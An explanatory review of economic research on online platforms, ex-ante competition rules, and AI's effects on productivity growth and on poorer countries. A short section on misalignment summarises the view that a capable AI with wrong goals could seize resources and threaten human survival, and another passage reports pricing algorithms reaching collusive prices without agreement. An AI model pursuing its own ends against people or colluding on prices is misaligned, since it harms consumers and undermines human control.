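Costa, Nicoletti and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Are online platforms killing the offline star?*, using data for 28 countries from 2013 to 2018. They matched the number of visits to the websites of platforms for shopping, accommodation, restaurants, transport and other services with the financial accounts of traditional firms in the same line of business. They then checked whether a firm's labour productivity grew faster than usual in the year after platform traffic was high, allowing for national trends and for worldwide trends in its industry.

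An increase in platform traffic from Spain's level to France's is associated with an average of 2.1 percentage points more labour productivity growth, and 5.5 points more in firms with fewer than ten employees. The effect is not statistically significant for firms with more than 100 employees, though the sample has few of them. The gains came from higher value added (sales minus the cost of bought-in goods and services), not from job cuts.

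Firms in the middle of the productivity range gained most from platforms, while those at either end gained little. Costa and colleagues suggest that the best firms had little left to gain and that the weakest lacked the skills to respond. Platforms may therefore narrow the gap between the middle and the top, but they don't seem to help the weakest firms catch up.

Most of the average effect comes from consumer marketplaces and transport, and the effect is not significant in other industries. Counts of website visits leave out people who use only an app, which matters a lot for taxis. Shops that close because of a platform drop out of the data, so the estimates describe the firms that survived.

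The gains also depended on competition among the platforms. Traditional firms gained more where the group of the eight largest platforms changed from year to year. The share of traffic those eight held made no clear difference. The OECD blog post *Platforms killed the offline star* (2021), which summarises the research, therefore stresses keeping platform markets "open and contestable".

### Rules set in advance

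Nicoletti, Vitale and Abate (2023), in *Competition, regulation and growth in a digitized world*, argue that ordinary competition law is too slow for digital markets and can't deal with all of their problems. Competition authorities usually act after a company has abused its position. But users go where other users are, and each new user brings data that improve the service, so a leading platform can become very hard to challenge while a case is still under way. To keep digital markets open, Nicoletti and colleagues therefore favour rules that apply before any abuse has occurred. The European Union's Digital Markets Act, which came into force in November 2022, takes this approach to "gatekeepers", the large platforms that other businesses depend on to reach their customers.

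An example is data portability, the right to take one's data from one platform to another. A seller with 5,000 good reviews on one marketplace will hesitate to move to a new one where it has none. If it can take the reviews along, the new marketplace has a better chance of attracting the seller.

Requiring companies to share data can backfire, as Nicoletti and colleagues acknowledge. New platforms may have to build systems for transferring data, a cost that is harder for a start-up to bear than for a large company. Companies may also invest less in collecting data if they have to share it. Limiting the requirement to gatekeepers would spare start-ups the cost, but the gatekeepers might still invest less in data collection.

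Nicoletti and colleagues report "considerable consensus" that digital markets need rules of this kind, but say the trade-offs often make agreement difficult. The consensus is not universal, and *Regulate for What?*, a white paper by Radic, Manne and Auer (2024) from the International Center for Law & Economics, questions the rationale and goals of such laws as more countries copy the European model.

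The platform study suggests that traditional firms do better when leading platforms can lose their position, but it doesn't test whether rules set in advance make that more likely. Its data end in 2018, four years before the Digital Markets Act came into force.

The dispute also makes it harder to extend the PMR indicators to digital markets, work that Nicoletti helped with. Requiring a licence or granting a legal monopoly clearly deserves a higher, more restrictive score, but it is less clear how to score a duty to share data. In energy, a country gets a lower score if the law makes the grid's owner carry its rivals' electricity. Treating data the same way assumes that the duty will bring in more competitors than it deters.

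## AI, productivity and the gap between rich and poor countries

Good managers and skilled staff helped firms profit from cloud computing and business software, and firms without such people tended to fall further behind. In April 2024, Nicoletti and four co-authors asked in *The impact of Artificial Intelligence on productivity, distribution and growth* whether AI would spread just as unevenly. Their answer depends partly on how much AI differs from earlier technologies.

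### AI as a production technology

Filippucci and colleagues describe an AI system in terms of its inputs and outputs. The inputs are skills, software, data and computing power, along with electricity and fast connections. The outputs are content such as text or program code, predictions and recommendations, or physical work such as driving when the system controls a machine. The inputs are strong complements, so more of one is of little use without the others. For example, a company with excellent data but no access to chips can't train a large model.

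They class AI as a general-purpose technology, one that industries across the economy use and that leads to further inventions. Their comparison with earlier examples runs roughly as follows:

| | Steam and electricity | Computers and the internet | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main output | Energy | Calculation and exchange of information | Predictions, optimisation and content |
| Tasks mainly affected | Physical | Routine cognitive tasks and communication | A broad range of cognitive tasks |
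| Works without people? | No | To a limited extent | Potentially to a high degree |
| Improves itself? | No | No | Yes |
| Helps to invent things? | No | Yes | Yes |

The "yes" for self-improvement mostly means that a model adjusts its own parameters during training. Sometimes a model also does this in use, as when a pricing program learns from sales. In 2024 Filippucci and colleagues treated AI that creates a new AI model as a future possibility. Computers also help people invent things, so AI is new mainly because it combines this ability with self-improvement and greater autonomy.

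Invention matters because automation alone gives productivity only a one-time boost. In a scenario by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek, AI makes cognitive work 30% more productive. Cognitive work is 60% of all labour, so AI raises total productivity by 18% over ten years, after which growth returns to its old rate of 1.5% a year. If AI instead speeds up research and raises annual growth by one percentage point, the same 18% gain takes about 17 years, but productivity keeps growing at the faster rate afterwards.

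Filippucci and colleagues consider the second scenario fairly optimistic. It implies that researchers become two-thirds more productive, while other cognitive workers become only 30% more productive, and that new inventions reach the whole economy immediately. Nicoletti's earlier research gives strong reasons to doubt that inventions spread so quickly.

### Why gains on tasks need not add up

By early 2024, firm-level studies, mostly of AI that predated ChatGPT, had found that labour productivity was between 0 and 11% higher in firms that used or developed AI. Experiments and staged roll-outs of generative AI, which produces text, code or images on request, had found gains of 10 to 56% on specific tasks, with the largest gain for programmers using a coding assistant. In customer support the average gain was 14%, but novices gained 34% and the most experienced staff hardly gained at all.

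The higher figures, such as 56%, measure productivity gains on particular tasks, not across a whole firm. Suppose an employee spends 10 hours of a 40-hour week writing reports, and AI halves the time. Her productivity at writing reports doubles, but she now does 40 hours' work in 35, so her overall productivity rises by about 14%. If one worker in ten has a job like hers and uses the tool, the gain for the economy is about 1.4%. The firms in the experiments were also unusually keen to try AI, so typical firms may gain less.

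Firms may also have to reorganise before they gain anything. Staff spend time on training and redesigning procedures, which national statistics mostly don't count as investment. Measured productivity can therefore be too low at first and too high later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Private data also slows diffusion, because a firm may use it to improve its own products, but competitors can't copy it as they might copy a production method.

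Even widespread use might not keep growth high, because workers may move to other industries. Filippucci and colleagues illustrate this with two sectors that each employ half the workforce. Productivity grows by 3% a year in IT and by 1% in personal services, so in the economy as a whole it grows by

$$0.5 \times 3\% + 0.5 \times 1\% = 2\%$$

AI then takes over much of the work in IT. If customers don't buy enough extra IT services to keep the staff employed, IT's share of employment might fall to 20%. Once the initial boost from automation has passed, growth is

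$$0.2 \times 3\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 1.4\%$$

If AI permanently raised IT's growth rate to 5%, total growth would still be only 1.8%. IT would have to grow at 6% for total growth to return to 2%. The economy is richer than it would have been without AI, but it grows more slowly from then on. This is a version of "Baumol's disease", named after the economist William Baumol, in which activities whose productivity is hard to raise make up a growing share of the economy.

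The employment shares in the example are invented, and the drag may be small. Filippucci and colleagues note that labour moving between sectors had very little effect on productivity growth in Europe and the United States in recent decades. A related column by Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, *Should AI stay or should AI go?*, adds that the drag may be weaker if AI improves nearly all tasks, since few slow sectors would then be left. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026), which Nicoletti did not co-write, models 65 American industries and finds that the drag stays small if buyers switch readily to whatever AI has made cheaper, or if labour and capital can move freely between industries.

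There is little sign so far of the job losses that would start the process. In an international survey, about 90% of firms said AI had not affected their employment over the past three years, according to *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI* (2026), a digest from the American National Bureau of Economic Research.

### Competition and collusion

Diffusion also depends on the price of AI, which depends in turn on competition among the companies that develop it. Filippucci and colleagues worry that a few companies will dominate. Models have tended to improve with more data and computing power, which a new company may not be able to afford. They have also tended to improve with use, which favours companies that already have many users. Large developers can also buy rivals before they become a threat. With little competition, prices would be higher and fewer firms would adopt AI.

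Expertise was concentrated among users as well. Fewer than 1% of American retail vacancies in 2022 listed AI skills, and the industry's ten largest AI employers had posted almost all of those. Filippucci and colleagues also see forces working against concentration, such as open-source models and methods that need less data.

Collusion is a separate worry. Competition authorities usually have to show that companies agreed to keep prices high, but in experiments, self-learning pricing programs have reached high prices without an agreement, so there may be no crime to prove. Evidence from real markets was scarce and contradictory when Filippucci and colleagues reviewed it.

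AI developers, on the other hand, may have good reasons to cooperate openly. They could warn one another about dangerous flaws, agree on standards for audits, or promise not to race. Filippucci and colleagues describe an "Assist Clause" in OpenAI's charter, under which a developer would pause its own research and help a rival that had made major advances towards artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is usually defined as AI that surpasses humans in nearly all cognitive domains.

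Filippucci and colleagues write that such cooperation is generally considered necessary but warn that it could make collusion easier. A promise to stop competing may conflict with EU competition law. Companies that notify each other of technical advances may reveal commercial secrets, and a common standard can shut out newcomers. The Associated Press reported that in September 2026 chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement.

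The warning is useful, but Filippucci and colleagues offer no test for deciding when the law should allow two companies to both delay a dangerous model, since this reduces a risk but also reduces competition between them.

### Misalignment, existential risk and AGI

Filippucci and colleagues write much less about the danger that humans might lose control of AI, and they mostly summarise other people's views. They cite the philosopher Nick Bostrom on the alignment problem, the question of whether an AI system's ultimate goals are good for humanity. A very capable system with the wrong goals could direct resources to its own ends and threaten human survival. They report arguments that this risk might justify slowing AI down or regulating it tightly. They also cite the economist Charles Jones, who doubts that self-regulation by one public-spirited developer would help much while profit-seeking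 rivals carry on.

Another proposal they summarise is to regulate computing power, since governments can detect and trace chips more easily than software, data or skills.

They don't recommend a slowdown themselves. Their most immediate priorities are competition and wide access to reliable AI, followed by training, education and redistribution for people who lose out. They favour rules that make developers test complex models and remove bias from training data, and they see outside audits before full commercial release as a useful option. They also want national and international governance that can keep up with rapid and unpredictable advances.

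They recommend a "portfolio approach" to AGI, which they take from a 2023 paper by Korinek and Su. It means drawing up contingency plans for a range of futures, from business as usual to AGI. They call such planning crucial but don't say what a government should do in each scenario.

### Why poorer countries may gain less

Wide access to AI is hardest to achieve where many people lack electricity or schooling. In *AI and the Global Productivity Divide*, Chaar and colleagues examined low-income countries, where GDP per person is about a fiftieth of the level in high-income countries, and lower-middle-income countries, where it is about a twentieth. They organised the evidence around three factors, which other economists multiply together to estimate the gain for a whole economy:

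$$\text{productivity gain} \approx \text{gain per task} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{adoption}$$

AI exposure is the share of tasks that AI could perform or assist with. Suppose AI raises productivity by 30% on those tasks, the tasks make up half of the total, and the share of firms using AI rises by 40 percentage points in ten years. The productivity gain is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6% over the decade. In a country with half the exposure, where adoption rises by only 4 points, the gain is 0.3%.

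Chaar and colleagues found no clear reason to expect the gain from AI per task to differ between rich and poor countries. Less skilled workers often gain more than skilled colleagues in the same occupation, but a British experiment with a representative sample found no such pattern between occupations. AI may help a novice call-centre worker do the job better without enabling a farm worker to do an engineer's job.

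Poor countries have more farming and fewer services such as finance and IT. The share of jobs exposed to AI in low-income countries is about half that in high-income ones. Chaar and colleagues estimate that the mix of industries alone makes the gains from AI about 40% smaller in low-income countries and 25% smaller in lower-middle-income ones.

Adoption is the largest obstacle. ChatGPT use per person in low-income countries was about a tenth of that in high-income countries, and it stayed close to zero in the poorest countries while growing quickly elsewhere. In low-income countries, 59% of people have no formal schooling, a group that includes almost no chatbot users, and 53% have no electricity. At $20 a month, a year of ChatGPT Plus costs about a quarter of the average annual income there.

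The usage figures cover one product and count people, so they are weak evidence of how firms use AI. They also can't show which barrier matters most, because the same people often lack schooling, electricity and money. India and the Philippines, which export many IT and business services, had more AI traffic relative to GDP than the rich countries in the comparison. But this measure makes AI use look high in populous, low-income countries, because a given number of visits is larger relative to a small GDP.

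Poor countries have some advantages, including a young workforce. About 75% of workers in low-income countries are under 40, and in the United States younger workers use AI more than older ones. Chaar and colleagues calculate that, if the same pattern held in poorer countries, their age structure could raise adoption by 5 to 10%. If 4% of workers would otherwise use AI, the share would rise to at most 4.4%.

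Knowledge may also spread through trade and foreign investment, for instance when a multinational company brings AI to a local subsidiary. The benefit of cheaper imports is limited, because a country that doesn't adopt AI finds it harder to sell its own exports. Poor countries also can't count on skipping older technologies. Many firms adopted mobile phones without ever having landlines, but advanced automation did not spread in the same way, and AI still needs electricity, devices and an internet connection.

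Chaar and colleagues list four short-term priorities in order of importance: energy and digital infrastructure, skills, finance, and institutions. They suggest training for particular industries, including farming, and loans or grants for equipment. They are cautious about building data centres in every country, because a region may need only a few. For the longer term, they recommend open trade, access to leading models, and using AI in health and education while continuously checking whether it works.

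They call their analysis "mainly qualitative". They judge the direction of each influence and conclude that the disadvantages probably outweigh the advantages, but they don't estimate the total effect. They also don't compare the returns on their proposed policies, so the ranking is a reasoned judgement. Putting electricity first makes sense because nothing else on the list works without it.

### Growth forecasts and the evidence of 2026

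Neither paper contains its own growth forecast. In their blog post on the 2024 paper, Filippucci and colleagues compare Daron Acemoglu's estimate of about 0.1% a year with forecasts of 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year. Over ten years, Acemoglu's estimate would make an economy about 1% larger, while the highest forecast would make it about 16% larger. His estimate is lower partly because he expects much less growth from the use of AI in invention.

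Several later estimates fall in between. Filippucci, Gal and colleagues used the three factors above in *Macroeconomic productivity gains from artificial intelligence in G7 economies*, a 2025 OECD study that Nicoletti did not work on. They assumed a 30% gain per task and that adoption would follow the path of electricity, of computers and the internet, or of mobile phones. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel based a higher forecast, published in Arab News, on past technological revolutions.

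| Forecast | Economy | Extra productivity growth, points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | United States | About 0.1 |
| OECD study of the G7 | Italy and Japan | 0.2–0.8 |
| OECD study of the G7 | United States and United Kingdom | 0.4–1.3 |
| Aghion and Bunel | General | 0.8–1.3 |
| Goldman Sachs | United States | 1.5 |

AI adoption has risen a great deal since the 2024 paper, when fewer than 5% of American firms reported using it. In 2025, 36.8% of individuals in OECD countries used generative AI, according to OECD data cited by the Washington think tank ITIF (2026). Among small and medium-sized firms in a 2026 OECD survey, 61% used at least one application that included AI, according to entnerd's *OECD Study*, a news summary.

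The survey's 61% covers a broader range of AI use than the G7 study's forecast, which in its fastest scenario reaches about 60% in the leading countries by 2034. The G7 study counts only firms that use AI regularly in core business functions, while most of the small firms in the survey were at an early stage. A firm that uses a chatbot to write advertisements would count in the survey but probably not in the forecast.

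In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a review he updates as evidence arrives, Imas concluded in March 2026 that revised national productivity figures showed signs of gains from AI. In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (2026), Bontadini, Corrado, Jona-Lasinio (a co-author of Nicoletti's) and others find that AI is already materially affecting official American figures. They attribute half of recent labour productivity growth to software and software research, though much software has nothing to do with AI.

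The assumptions about what AI can do have become outdated faster. The G7 study bases exposure on the language models of 2023, with or without extra software, and its formula has no term for invention. The 2024 paper treats AI that helps build its successors as a future possibility. Such work is now routine at Anthropic, a leading developer, which estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

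Forecasts built on 2023 models therefore probably understate what AI can do, although Anthropic's figure measures who leads the work, not how much faster the work gets done. Faster invention by itself would do little for a country without reliable electricity, and it could widen the gap that Chaar and colleagues describe.
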